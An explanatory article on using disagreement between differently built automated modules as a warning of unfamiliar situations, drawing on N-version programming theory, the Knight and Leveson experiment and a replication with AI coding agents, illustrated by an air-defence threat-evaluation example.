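# Disagreement Between Differently Built Automated Modules as a Warning of Unfamiliar Situations

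## What does it mean to use disagreement as a warning?

A decision-support system analyzes information for a person but leaves the decision to them. Some of these systems contain several modules, automated components that each give their own assessment of the same situation. Engineers often call them "channels" or "versions". Modules that work in different ways sometimes disagree about a case, and the system can report the disagreement to the person as a sign that the case may be new, ambiguous or staged by an adversary. The idea grew out of fault-tolerant computing, which aims to keep a computer system working after part of it fails.

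In air defence, for example, an operator has to judge whether a radar track, the record of one object's movements, belongs to a threat. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, explain that this judgment usually rests on capability, meaning whether the aircraft could do damage, and intent, meaning whether its crew wants to. Capability is fairly easy to assess, but intent is harder because the operator has to infer it from clues such as speed, heading, altitude and radar emissions, and the inference is often subjective. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), recalls how the Vincennes, a US cruiser with the automated Aegis defence system, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board.

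Suppose the operator's system has two modules. Module A calculates how soon the aircraft could reach a site the operator is protecting, and how directly it is flying there. Module B compares the aircraft's movements with stored profiles of known attack manoeuvres. Each gives the track a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (certain threat). A separate comparator measures the difference between the scores. If the difference exceeds the designers' threshold, say 0.3, the system raises a flag to tell the operator that the modules disagree. If A gives 0.2 and B gives 0.8, the difference is 0.6 and the flag appears. The operator can then look at both scores, consult another sensor or try to radio the pilot. If A gives 0.2 and B gives 0.3, no flag appears and the operator treats the track as routine.

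Published designs come fairly close to this. Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, propose running three tiers of models at once. The simplest pick out aircraft that change speed abruptly or enter prohibited airspace. A middle tier converts quantities such as the time to reach a site into threat values between 0 and 1. The most elaborate tier estimates the probability that an aircraft will attack or destroy a particular site, which requires detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and habits. The system may show the operator separate rankings from different middle-tier models or merge them into one list. In either case, the operator confirms or orders any engagement. With separate lists, an operator under pressure has to notice when two models rank the same aircraft very differently, a check that a comparator performs automatically.

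### Copies and differences

Redundancy means having more than one module do the same job. Diversity means that the redundant modules differ in design, data, sensors, method or builders. A system can have many redundant modules with no diversity among them, and the kind of fault it can catch depends on whether it has redundancy alone or both.

Random hardware faults, such as a failed chip or a corrupted bit of memory, tend to strike one machine at a time. Running identical copies of module A on two computers is a good defence against them, because the damaged copy will usually give a different score from the healthy one. But a design fault is present in every copy. If A's programmers confused feet with metres when reading altitude, both copies return the same wrong score and the comparator finds a gap of zero. More generally, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini,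 2001) states that when a situation triggers a design fault, all identical copies exposed to it fail together. The natural defence against design faults is to compare modules that run different code.

Identical copies can still protect against some failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronized copies of the same software and tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software. Many of those failures occurred only in particular momentary states of the operating system and the programs running on it, and the two machines were rarely in the same state at the same moment. Running two copies therefore helps with crashes, but it should help much less with a module that misjudges a certain kind of aircraft, because the misjudgment comes from the method and the input, which are the same in both copies.

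The distinction still causes confusion in writing about AI. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends running identical AI components side by side, accepting a result only when they agree, and letting an operator review the rest. Its examples include the two AI chips in Tesla's driving computer. The guide offers this pattern as protection against both hardware that produces malicious data and AI components that make bad decisions. The pattern is sound for the first purpose but doubtful for the second, because two copies of a trained model that receive the same input will normally return the same answer, good or bad.

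Engineers used identical spares before they used differently built versions. Avizienis traces this history in *Dependable Computing Depends on Structured Fault Tolerance* (1995), starting with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's work on computers for uncrewed spacecraft, which began in the late 1950s. Missions might last ten years or more with nobody on hand to make repairs, so designers turned to spare subsystems. As software grew more complex, designers could no longer count on removing every design fault before use, and spares had the same faults as the originals. In 1975 a group at the University of California, Los Angeles set out to adapt to software the voting among several channels already used in hardware. Chen and Avizienis described the resulting method, N-version programming, in papers of 1977 and 1978. Separate teams write two or more versions of a program to the same specification,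 the system runs all of them on every input, and a decision algorithm checks the outputs for a consensus.

Using separate teams is one way to get diversity. Managers can also force it, for instance by assigning each team a different programming language. Functional diversity goes further by giving the modules different inputs and having them work on different principles, as when an aircraft carries instruments that estimate its speed by different physical means. In the radar example, A and B differ in method but use the same radar track. If the radar misplaces the aircraft, both modules start from the same wrong position. This is a common cause, meaning one fault or condition that makes several modules fail together. Feeding B from an infrared sensor instead would remove this particular common cause.

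### Voting and flagging

N-version programming was mainly a way to get a correct output without human help. It usually relies on voting, which uses the majority output and discards the rest. If the radar system had a third module, C, and it rated a track a threat while A and B rated it harmless, a voter would report "harmless" and the operator would never learn that C differed. Voting suits a flight-control computer that must issue commands many times a second. But when an operator has time to look again, the discarded output may be the most useful information available, particularly if only C recognised a new manoeuvre. A system can also do both, acting on the majority output and reporting the disagreement.

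When two modules disagree, neither has a majority. Avizienis notes that a pair of versions can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it, so the system must either shut down safely or call on some further recovery process. Airbus flight controls respond automatically. Bishop (1995) explains in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that one computer monitors another of different design, the pair shuts down if their outputs differ by more than a set margin, and other pairs take over. Air defence has no equivalent of a safe shutdown, since holding fire can be as deadly as firing, so a person has to resolve the disagreement.

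Bishop gives some evidence that majority voting can hide faults that disagreement would reveal. It comes from software testing, where engineers run several versions of a program on the same inputs to expose faults. In one project, on a reactor protection program, the testers analysed all three versions after any discrepancy, and they found 31 of 33 distinct faults. Two other experiments counted a fault as detected only if a majority vote identified it, and they found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. A vote misses the fault whenever the outvoted version was the correct one. The comparison is imperfect because the programs were different and the reactor testers also retested after each repair, which uncovers faults that earlier ones had masked. Bishop offers the voting rule as only part of the explanation.

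A calculation in the same review supports this. Suppose that each version independently has a 90% chance of containing no faults. A voting trio has a fault-free majority about 97% of the time. A pair that takes a safe action on any disagreement is in danger only if both versions are faulty, so it is safe 99% of the time, with one module fewer. However, every disagreement now causes an interruption. Whether the assumption of independence is realistic is contested.

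### Four outcomes

In the table's example, the track is really a harmless airliner, and any score above 0.5 counts as the answer "threat". The table shows what happens when the comparator receives only the yes-or-no answers, and when it receives the scores and applies the threshold of 0.3.

| Outcome | Module A | Module B | Comparing yes-or-no answers | Comparing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.10 | 0.20 | No flag | No flag (gap 0.10) |
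| One wrong | 0.10 | 0.80 | Flag | Flag (gap 0.70) |
| Both wrong, different outputs | 0.55 | 0.95 | No flag | Flag (gap 0.40) |
| Both wrong, same output | 0.90 | 0.90 | No flag | No flag (gap 0) |

Engineers call it a coincident failure when two or more modules are wrong on the same case. If the wrong outputs also match, so that no flag appears, the result is an undetected shared error. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so when a pair of modules gives yes-or-no outputs, every coincident failure is an undetected shared error. Two wrong modules can disagree only if their outputs allow more than one wrong answer, as scores and detailed labels do. For example, if one module labels an airliner a "missile" and the other labels it an "attack aircraft", the disagreement is visible, but it disappears if both report only "threat".

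Bishop reports unusual pairs of faults from the reactor project in which one program always produced a 1 when it failed and the other always produced a 0. The two could never fail on the same case, because the first could fail only when the correct value was 0 and the second only when it was 1. Every failure in such a pair therefore shows up as a disagreement, but a designer can hardly count on getting modules with opposite biases like these.

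Comparing modules' scores can produce both false alarms and missed disagreements. If two modules give an airliner scores of 0.05 and 0.45, both classify it correctly, but the gap of 0.40 raises a flag, which is a false alarm if the case needed no review. Scores of 0.45 and 0.55 lead to different classifications, but the gap of 0.10 is too small to raise a flag. Lowering the gap threshold catches more of these disagreements but also produces more false alarms.

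No threshold helps with the bottom row of the table, and the problem is older than electronic computers. Gaspard de Prony, who directed the calculation of a large set of French mathematical tables in the 1790s, had different people work out the same numbers separately and checked the results by whether they agreed. On many occasions, three or more of them returned the same wrong figure.

### What a flag can mean

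Suppose the flag appears, with A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. One of the modules may have a fault, either a temporary hardware error or a design mistake. The case may be borderline, such as an aircraft whose course passes near the protected site but not over it, so that reasonable methods reach different conclusions. The specification may be unclear. If nobody decided whether an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft counts as a threat, the two teams may have made different assumptions. The situation may be unfamiliar, meaning unlike the cases the modules were designed for, tested on or trained on. Or an adversary may be fooling one method but not the other with a deceptive course or false radar returns.

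The gap is 0.6 in all of these cases, so the operator cannot tell from it which one has occurred. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about disagreements that manufacturers have recorded in working systems. Some may reflect design faults that diversity caught, but others may come from brief hardware faults that identical copies would have handled, or from two correct versions that happened to differ. Correct versions can differ when more than one action is acceptable. Bishop gives the examples of a reactor protection system near its limit, which may either shut the reactor down or wait, and a railway signalling system, which may hold either of two trains to let the other pass.

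Unclear specifications can cause serious faults that comparing versions may miss. In the reactor project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote the three versions, and every fault that comparing them revealed came from omissions or ambiguities in the written requirements. Five of the faults each appeared in only one version, where a comparison exposes them. Two appeared in two versions at once, and a system using only those two versions could have missed them.

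### The claims underneath

Using disagreement as a warning depends on three claims, any one of which could be false while the other two are true. One is that the modules fail differently, so that when one is wrong, the other is usually right or at least wrong in another way. Building the modules differently is meant to make them fail differently, but doesn't guarantee it. In a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

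The next claim is that unfamiliar cases make the modules disagree. The reasoning is that testing corrects both modules towards the same right answers on familiar aircraft, while nothing makes them agree on a kind of aircraft that neither has encountered. This is plausible but won't always hold. A new type of drone might be too slow to score high on A and match none of B's stored profiles, so both modules would score it low.

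The remaining claim is that a flag leads the operator to a better decision than they would have made without it. This requires time, another source of information and a willingness to act on it. In an AIhub essay, Dietterich recommends both ensembles of diverse models and human checks of alarms. He argues from studies of organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, and does not test the combination. He also gives a case in which human checking would fail. Staff at a police control room could carefully check each match from a face-recognition system, but an officer wearing a camera with the same software could not do so while facing someone who may be armed.

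## How likely are two modules to be wrong together?

If two modules each get 1 case in 100 wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 case in 10,000. Hardware designers have long multiplied failure rates this way, but for design faults the result is usually too low. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically that, because some cases are harder than others, programs written by separate teams should on average fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

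### The difficulty function

The argument depends on a quantity, θ(x), which later authors named the difficulty function. For each possible case x, θ(x) is the probability that a module produced by a given development process gets that case wrong. Any finished module is either always right or always wrong on x, so the uncertainty is about which module the process will produce. Suppose an air force hired 100 teams to build module A separately, and 30 of the modules rated a certain airliner a threat. The difficulty of that airliner would be about 0.3. A different process, such as one with better test data, could give the same airliner a different difficulty.

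Littlewood and colleagues give a small example in which a process can produce only four programs, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, and only five cases can occur. On one case, the programs with probabilities of 20% and 40% fail, so its difficulty is 0.6. On another, which makes up 99% of use, no program fails, so its difficulty is 0. Over all five cases, weighted by how often each occurs, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs chosen separately both fail 0.37% of the time, far more than the roughly 0.003% you get by multiplying 0.58% by itself.

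### Why separate teams fail together

To derive the general result, we start with a single known case x. Two teams use the same process but work separately, so their modules fail independently on any one case. Each module gets x wrong with probability θ(x), so both get it wrong with probability θ(x)².

In use, however, nobody knows which case will come next. Let E[ ] stand for the average over all cases, weighted by how often each occurs. A single module is wrong with probability E[θ], and both modules are wrong with probability E[θ²]. The definition of variance then gives:

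P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here (E[θ])² is the probability that both modules are wrong if their errors are independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every case that can arise is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought such equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate the result with two coins. Half the time, conditions give each coin a 40% chance of tails, and the other half, a 60% chance. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, and multiplying those chances gives a 25% chance of two tails. The true figure is 26%, the average of 16% and 36%. It is higher because the same conditions affect both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

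The gap is small for the coins because their two conditions are similar, but it can be far larger when most cases are easy and a few are very hard. Suppose 99% of the tracks that reach the radar system are familiar, with θ = 0.001, and the other 1% are unfamiliar, with θ = 0.5. Each module is wrong on about 0.6% of all tracks, and multiplying the two modules' error rates gives 0.0036% as the share on which both are wrong. The actual share is 0.25%, about 70 times as high, and nearly all of these tracks are unfamiliar.

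With the same numbers, if an operator discovers that A was wrong about a track, the chance that B is also wrong about it rises from 0.6% to 42%. This is because A's error means the track was probably a hard one.

Unreliable modules can therefore fail independently while reliable ones do not. If θ were 0.3 on every case, the modules would fail often but independently. Eckhardt and Lee also tried a hypothetical set of cases in which no difficulty exceeded 0.1 and a single program failed on only 2 cases in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, a majority vote among five would have brought the failure probability below one in a billion, but because difficulty varied from case to case, it took seventeen programs.

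Experiments have found more coincident failures than would be expected if failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, counted 429 among AI-written programs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Differences in difficulty between tests are enough to produce such an excess, so it does not show that the programs copied one another. In a similar comparison, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately because their independence baseline treats all tests as equally hard.

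### Using different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to two modules from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to modules from different processes, for example with different algorithms or programming languages. Each process has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The teams still work separately, so the chance that both modules get a particular case wrong is θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over cases gives:

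P(both wrong) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov(θ_A, θ_B), is positive if the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the modules then fail together less often than independent modules would. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that, in the extreme, two faulty modules might never fail together. This happens if, on every case, at least one of the two processes is certain to produce a module that gets it right.

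In the radar example, module A, which scores arrival times, may misclassify slow attackers, while module B, which matches stored profiles, may misclassify attackers flying a new pattern. Suppose half of the unfamiliar 1% are slow attackers flying a known pattern and half are fast attackers flying a new one. θ_A is 0.9 and θ_B is 0.1 for the slow attackers, and the reverse for the fast ones. Each module is wrong as often as before, on about 0.6% of all tracks. But both are now wrong on only 0.09% of tracks, compared with 0.25% when both had a difficulty of 0.5 on every unfamiliar track.

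Even so, 0.09% is 25 times the independence figure. The covariance is still positive because the unfamiliar 1% of tracks are harder for both modules than the familiar 99%. It would be negative only if the modules complemented each other almost perfectly. For example, if A were wrong on 99.9% of the slow attackers and B on only 0.1%, with the reverse for new manoeuvres, both would be wrong on about 0.001% of tracks, less than a third of the independence figure. A designer can therefore gain a lot from using different methods even if the modules' errors are far from independent.

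Using different sensors doesn't guarantee that modules will fail independently either. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, consider a reactor protection system in which one channel uses temperature readings and the other uses pressure readings. They conclude that the channels' failures would probably still be positively correlated, because a situation that is hard for the designers of one channel may well be hard for the designers of the other. They regard separate sensors as an effective way to improve reliability, but say that an assessor still has to find out how dependent the channels are.

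The reliability of each method also matters. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, a mixed pair AB fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. Littlewood and colleagues warn in their review of these models that AB can still do worse than AA if B's method is much less reliable. They add that two methods individually worse than A and B might make the best pair if their difficulties differ enough. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the model to image classifiers, lists conditions under which varied design choices should reduce shared failures. The choices should be logically unrelated, the failures they tend to cause should have different sources, and no option should be better overall.

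### From failures to flags

Eckhardt and Lee counted every coincident failure as a system failure, whether or not the wrong outputs matched. They had in mind critical functions, such as flight control, where they assumed no higher authority could step in. Designers of a warning system assume that a person can do something useful with a disagreement, so the chance of flagging a disagreement matters as much as the chance of failure.

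With yes-or-no outputs, two modules disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If both come from the same process, A is wrong and B right with probability θ(1−θ), and B is wrong and A right with the same probability. The chance of a flag on a given case is therefore:

P(flag) = 2θ(1−θ)

The chance of a flag is zero when θ = 0, peaks at one half when θ = 0.5, and falls back to zero when θ = 1. Cases with difficulties of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an 18% chance of raising a flag. When no flag appears, both modules are almost certainly right on the easier case and almost certainly wrong on the harder one. So the cases that nearly any module from the process would get wrong are among the least likely to raise a flag.

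For modules built by different methods, the chance of a flag is θ_A(1−θ_B) + θ_B(1−θ_A). The table applies both formulas to 10,000 tracks. Of these, 9,900 are familiar, with θ = 0.001 as before, and 100 are unfamiliar. In the last column, the unfamiliar tracks are the even mix of slow attackers and new manoeuvres described above.

| Expected number of tracks | Same method, θ = 0.5 on unfamiliar tracks | Same method, θ = 0.9 on unfamiliar tracks | Different methods, 0.9 and 0.1 |
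|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, flagged | 50 | 18 | 82 |
| Unfamiliar, both wrong, no flag | 25 | 81 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar, both right, no flag | 25 | 1 | 9 |
| Familiar, flagged | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are unfamiliar tracks | 72% | 48% | 81% |

With θ = 0.5, a flag raises the probability that a track is unfamiliar from 1% to about 72%. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence, lowering that probability only to 0.5%. Both modules are wrong on half of the unfamiliar tracks that are not flagged.

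When θ rises to 0.9, the modules perform worse but the system raises fewer flags. The total number of flags falls from about 70 to 38, while the number of tracks on which both modules are wrong rises from 25 to 81. Only 18% of unfamiliar tracks now trigger a flag, and on 81% both modules are wrong without triggering one. An operator who judged the system by its number of flags would think it had improved.

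*Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015), a machine-learning paper about combining many classifiers, contains a general form of this result. If R is the modules' average error rate, the average chance of disagreement can't exceed 2R(1−R), the figure for independent errors. The average falls below that limit by twice the variance of θ. In the table's θ = 0.5 column, independence would predict 119 flags instead of 70. Varying difficulty therefore makes shared errors more common and flags rarer.

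A simple piece of accounting connects the two effects. Whenever a module is wrong, the other module is either right, which produces a disagreement, or wrong too. As *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) sets out, the average error rate therefore splits into a part due to disagreement and a part due to joint error. For two modules with yes-or-no outputs:

average error rate = ½ × flag rate + rate at which both are wrong

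With θ = 0.5, the average error rate is 0.60%, half the flag rate is 0.35%, and the remaining 0.25% is shared error. Operators of a working system can count flags without knowing the right answers. To find the rate of shared error, they also need the modules' average error rate, which requires someone to establish what the tracks really were. A low flag rate could mean either that both modules are excellent or that both are bad and make the same mistakes.

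### What the formulas assume

Eckhardt and Lee treat each module as a separate random draw from all the modules the process could have produced. Salako and Strigini note that a shared education does not violate this assumption. If every engineer learned from textbooks with the same blind spot, θ is high for the cases in it, and the formulas already include the effect. The assumption fails when some event during the project affects both modules.

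Suppose again that the requirements don't cover reconnaissance aircraft. Both teams ask the project manager, who makes a guess that has an even chance of being right and sends it to both. Each module then has a difficulty of 0.5 on such aircraft, and the formula predicts a flag half the time. But the modules are either both right or both wrong, so no flag ever appears.

Testing both modules on the same cases can have a similar effect, because faults that the tests miss may survive in both. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) shows that two modules from the same process are more likely to fail together if they share a set of tests than if they have separate sets of equal quality. But the paper also argues that sharing can be worthwhile when tests take a lot of work to write but little to run. Each module can then go through twice as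 many tests, and the additional faults removed may matter more than the lost diversity.

They also examine back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the modules on the same cases and repair the cause of any disagreement. If the modules always give the same wrong output when both fail, as they must with yes-or-no answers, this testing never reveals a shared error. Each repair corrects one module on a case that the other already got right. After exhaustive testing and perfect repairs, the modules would agree on every case, and all their remaining errors would be shared. The pair could then no longer warn of errors through disagreement, even though each module had improved. Engineers who want to keep the warning need another way to check answers, at least on a sample of cases where the modules agree.

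Contact between the teams can also help. Correcting an error in the requirements removes a likely source of faults from both modules, and a manager who learns which algorithm one team has chosen can tell the other team to use a different one. Boeing decided against diverse application software for its 777 airliner partly because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Salako and Strigini argue that isolation is a matter of degree, and that some communication may give a better system than either complete isolation or a single version.

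The formulas also assume that each case is an independent draw from a fixed mix, but successive radar readings of one aircraft are closely related. If both modules misjudge the aircraft on one reading, they will probably misjudge it on the next, so ten readings of one aircraft without a flag are much weaker evidence than one reading from each of ten aircraft. Treating the whole track as one case avoids this problem. The mix can also change. If an enemy learns which tracks have a high θ and flies more of them, the averages worked out for peacetime traffic no longer apply.

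The results are also averages over all the pairs of modules that the process could have produced, while an operator has just one pair. In the θ = 0.5 example, the 100 unfamiliar tracks might all involve the same new drone, which any given module either always recognises or never does. Half of all possible pairs would then flag all 100 tracks, a quarter would get them all right, and a quarter would get them all wrong without a single flag. On average, pairs would still flag 50% of the tracks, even though each pair would flag either all of them or none.

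Nobody knows θ in practice, because measuring it would take many separately built modules and a real project pays for two or three. But for two modules from the same process, E[θ²] can't exceed E[θ] multiplied by the largest value of θ on any case, which gives a rough limit. With θ = 0.5 on unfamiliar tracks, this limit is 0.5 × 0.6%, or 0.3%, not far above the true 0.25%. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood and colleagues describe a similar bound, which multiplies an upper limit on one version's failure probability by the highest probability that any single fault is present. An assessor could use it with expert estimates, though the result would be no more reliable than the guess about the worst case.

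### More possible answers

Yes-or-no outputs are the least favourable for a warning system, because two wrong answers always match. With more detailed labels they may differ. Let m be the probability that the two outputs match when both are wrong, and assume that correct outputs always match. On a case of difficulty θ:

P(flag) = 2θ(1−θ) + (1−m)θ²

P(both wrong, no flag) = mθ²

Setting m = 1 gives the yes-or-no formula. With m = 0, a case is flagged whenever both modules are wrong, and the chance of a flag rises steadily towards certainty as cases get harder. Popov and Littlewood use these two extremes as their worst and best cases for back-to-back testing, because their model cannot determine how often wrong outputs match. For θ = 0.9, 18% of cases are flagged if m = 1, about 59% if m = 0.5, and 99% if m = 0.

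Having many labels doesn't guarantee that m is small. If a decoy imitates a fighter, both modules will tend to answer "fighter", however many other labels are available. De Prony's human calculators made matching errors even though almost any wrong number was possible. Scores work in much the same way as labels, except that the comparator's threshold partly determines what counts as a match. The formulas don't count flags on cases that both modules get right.

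### More modules

With three modules from the same process and yes-or-no outputs, a comparator that flags any disagreement raises a flag with probability 3θ(1−θ), which is 1.5 times the probability with two modules. All three are wrong, without a flag, with probability θ³. On cases with θ = 0.5, going from two modules to three raises the flag rate from 50% to 75% and lowers the rate of undetected shared errors from 25% to 12.5%. On cases with θ = 0.9, the flag rate rises only from 18% to 27%, and all three modules are wrong on 73% of cases. Flagging more than half of these cases would take seven modules. The third module also makes flags on familiar cases 1.5 times as common, so a flag from three modules is no better a sign of an unfamiliar track than a flag from two.

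Voting among the three modules would increase errors on the hardest cases. If each module is wrong with probability θ, the majority is wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is 97% at θ = 0.9, compared with 90% for a single module. Eckhardt and Lee found that whenever θ exceeds 0.5 on a set of cases, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on them. Machine-learning researchers use the same calculation for much larger ensembles. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimate of the vote's error rate that starts from the share of voters that are wrong on each case, which corresponds to θ.

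Adding modules built by different methods should help a warning system more than adding modules built by the same method. Littlewood and Miller studied systems that fail only if every module fails. A comparator that flags any disagreement is similar when answers are yes or no, because it misses an error only if every module is wrong. They proved that if the available methods are otherwise equivalent, it is best to use all of them and divide the modules among them as evenly as possible. With five modules and methods A, B and C, for example, AABBC is better than AAABC. They found no similarly simple rule for systems that take a majority vote among three modules. Littlewood and colleagues note that three voting modules built by different methods can be less reliable than three built by the same method.

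## Do differently built modules fail independently in practice?

Eckhardt and Lee's formula explains why separately built modules should fail together more often than they would by chance, but experiments are needed to measure how much more often. The best-known experiment closely resembles the air-defence example. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports on 27 programs that students had written separately to decide whether radar echoes came from a threat that justified launching a missile.

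### The 1986 experiment

Nine of the programs came from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California, Irvine. Each takes up to 100 simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions (such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius), and combines the results to determine whether to unlock the launch button. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification beforehand to remove ambiguities that had caused trouble in an earlier project. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, but let them choose their own methods and consult any books. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The cases were different for each program, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

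The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases and checked the outputs against those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each program returned 241 yes-or-no values per case, most of them intermediate results, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

By this standard the programs were good. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and even the worst program was right on 99% of cases. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate P, the probability that two or more programs would fail on a given case if their failures were independent. Over n cases the expected number of such coincidences is nP, and they measured how many standard deviations the observed number, K, lay from it:

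z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1−P))

In 1,000,000 test cases, there were 1,255 on which more than one of the 27 programs failed. The test for independence gave a z of 100.5, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Calculating back from z, we would expect about 126 such cases if the programs failed independently, so they failed together roughly ten times as often as expected. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

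That tenfold excess is an average over very different pairs. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. An operator comparing these two would have had no warning of the Virginia program's failures unless the wrong outputs differed. But in 54 of the 90 pairs of one Virginia and one Irvine program that each failed at least once, the two programs never failed on the same case. Some of those programs failed so rarely that chance alone could explain the lack of shared failures.

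The faults were often mundane. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. That fault made two or more programs fail together in only eight cases. People can therefore make the same mistake without their programs failing on the same inputs, because the rest of the code affects which inputs trigger it.

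Knight and Leveson stressed that their result applied to one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. But they also noted that each test represented an unusual event, since real radar echoes hardly change from one scan to the next. If such an event happened every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years. Operators most need warnings about unusual events, though the specification covered all the events in these tests.

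### The dispute over the result

Avizienis, whose group had developed N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment in a series of papers. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly complained that the students had worked too casually. They argued that N-version programming requires strict rules for communication and testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it. The students' programs were also far more reliable than those in an earlier experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which failed on 27% of tests on average, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA tests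 may have been chosen to be difficult. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures.

The critics also pointed to UCLA's own later study, in which six teams wrote the same program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that independence concerns failures, and that counting identical faults cannot establish it. In their own programs, faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code had caused failures on the same inputs. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for theirs, and prescribed the algorithms so closely that the six programs had practically the same design. Two of the five faults that tests found after acceptance in the UCLA study were identical, a hint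 that shared faults survive testing better than others do.

The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's position comes from a NASA-led group that included Kelly. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 cases, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson could find no published test of independence in the UCLA study, though they were defending their own work.

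One of Joseph's objections was that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors on the same case, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority of the versions failed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no output when it should has also failed, which is true of flight controls. But the objection matters more for a warning system than for the systems the two sides had in mind, because a person comparing the outputs would still see two programs disagree if they were wrong in different ways. The 1,255 coincident failures are therefore an upper limit on the cases in which programs shared an undetected error. Since no more than eight programs ever failed at once, comparing all 27 would have exposed every failure that the tests found.

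### Programs written by AI agents

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct code. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked each combination for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case screening like the original one. These 48 programs were then run on a million cases, and 27 of them never failed, a much larger share than the students' six out of 27.

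The rest still tended to fail together, so the total of 429 coincident-failure cases was almost four times the 115 expected. The 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 such cases, when about three would be expected if they failed independently.

Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. To find out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger when they are nearly in line. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 1, while the circumcircle has a radius of about 5. A program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly conclude that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification,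 but this one looks more like a plain error on a hard part of the task. They did find that a real ambiguity about how to measure an angle accounts for a smaller group of failures.

The 48 programs can form 1,128 different pairs. The table sorts these by what an operator could learn from comparing the two outputs.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Failures that a comparison would expose |
|---|---|---|
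| Neither program ever failed | 351 | None to expose |
| Only one program had failures | 567 | All |
| Both had failures, on different sets of inputs | 89 | At least some |
| Both had failures, on exactly the same inputs | 121 | Only those where the wrong outputs differed |

So in half of all pairs, every failure would have shown up as a disagreement. The bottom row is the worrying one because, of the 210 pairs in which both programs had failures, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. That number is possible only if sixteen of the 21 faulty programs had identical sets of failures and two others shared a different set.

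Modules that fail on the same input may still give different wrong outputs, since 241 values can be wrong in many combinations. But modules that make the circumcircle mistake are likely to give matching outputs, because whether the points fit inside the circle is a yes-or-no question, and later results that depend on the answer will usually be wrong in the same way.

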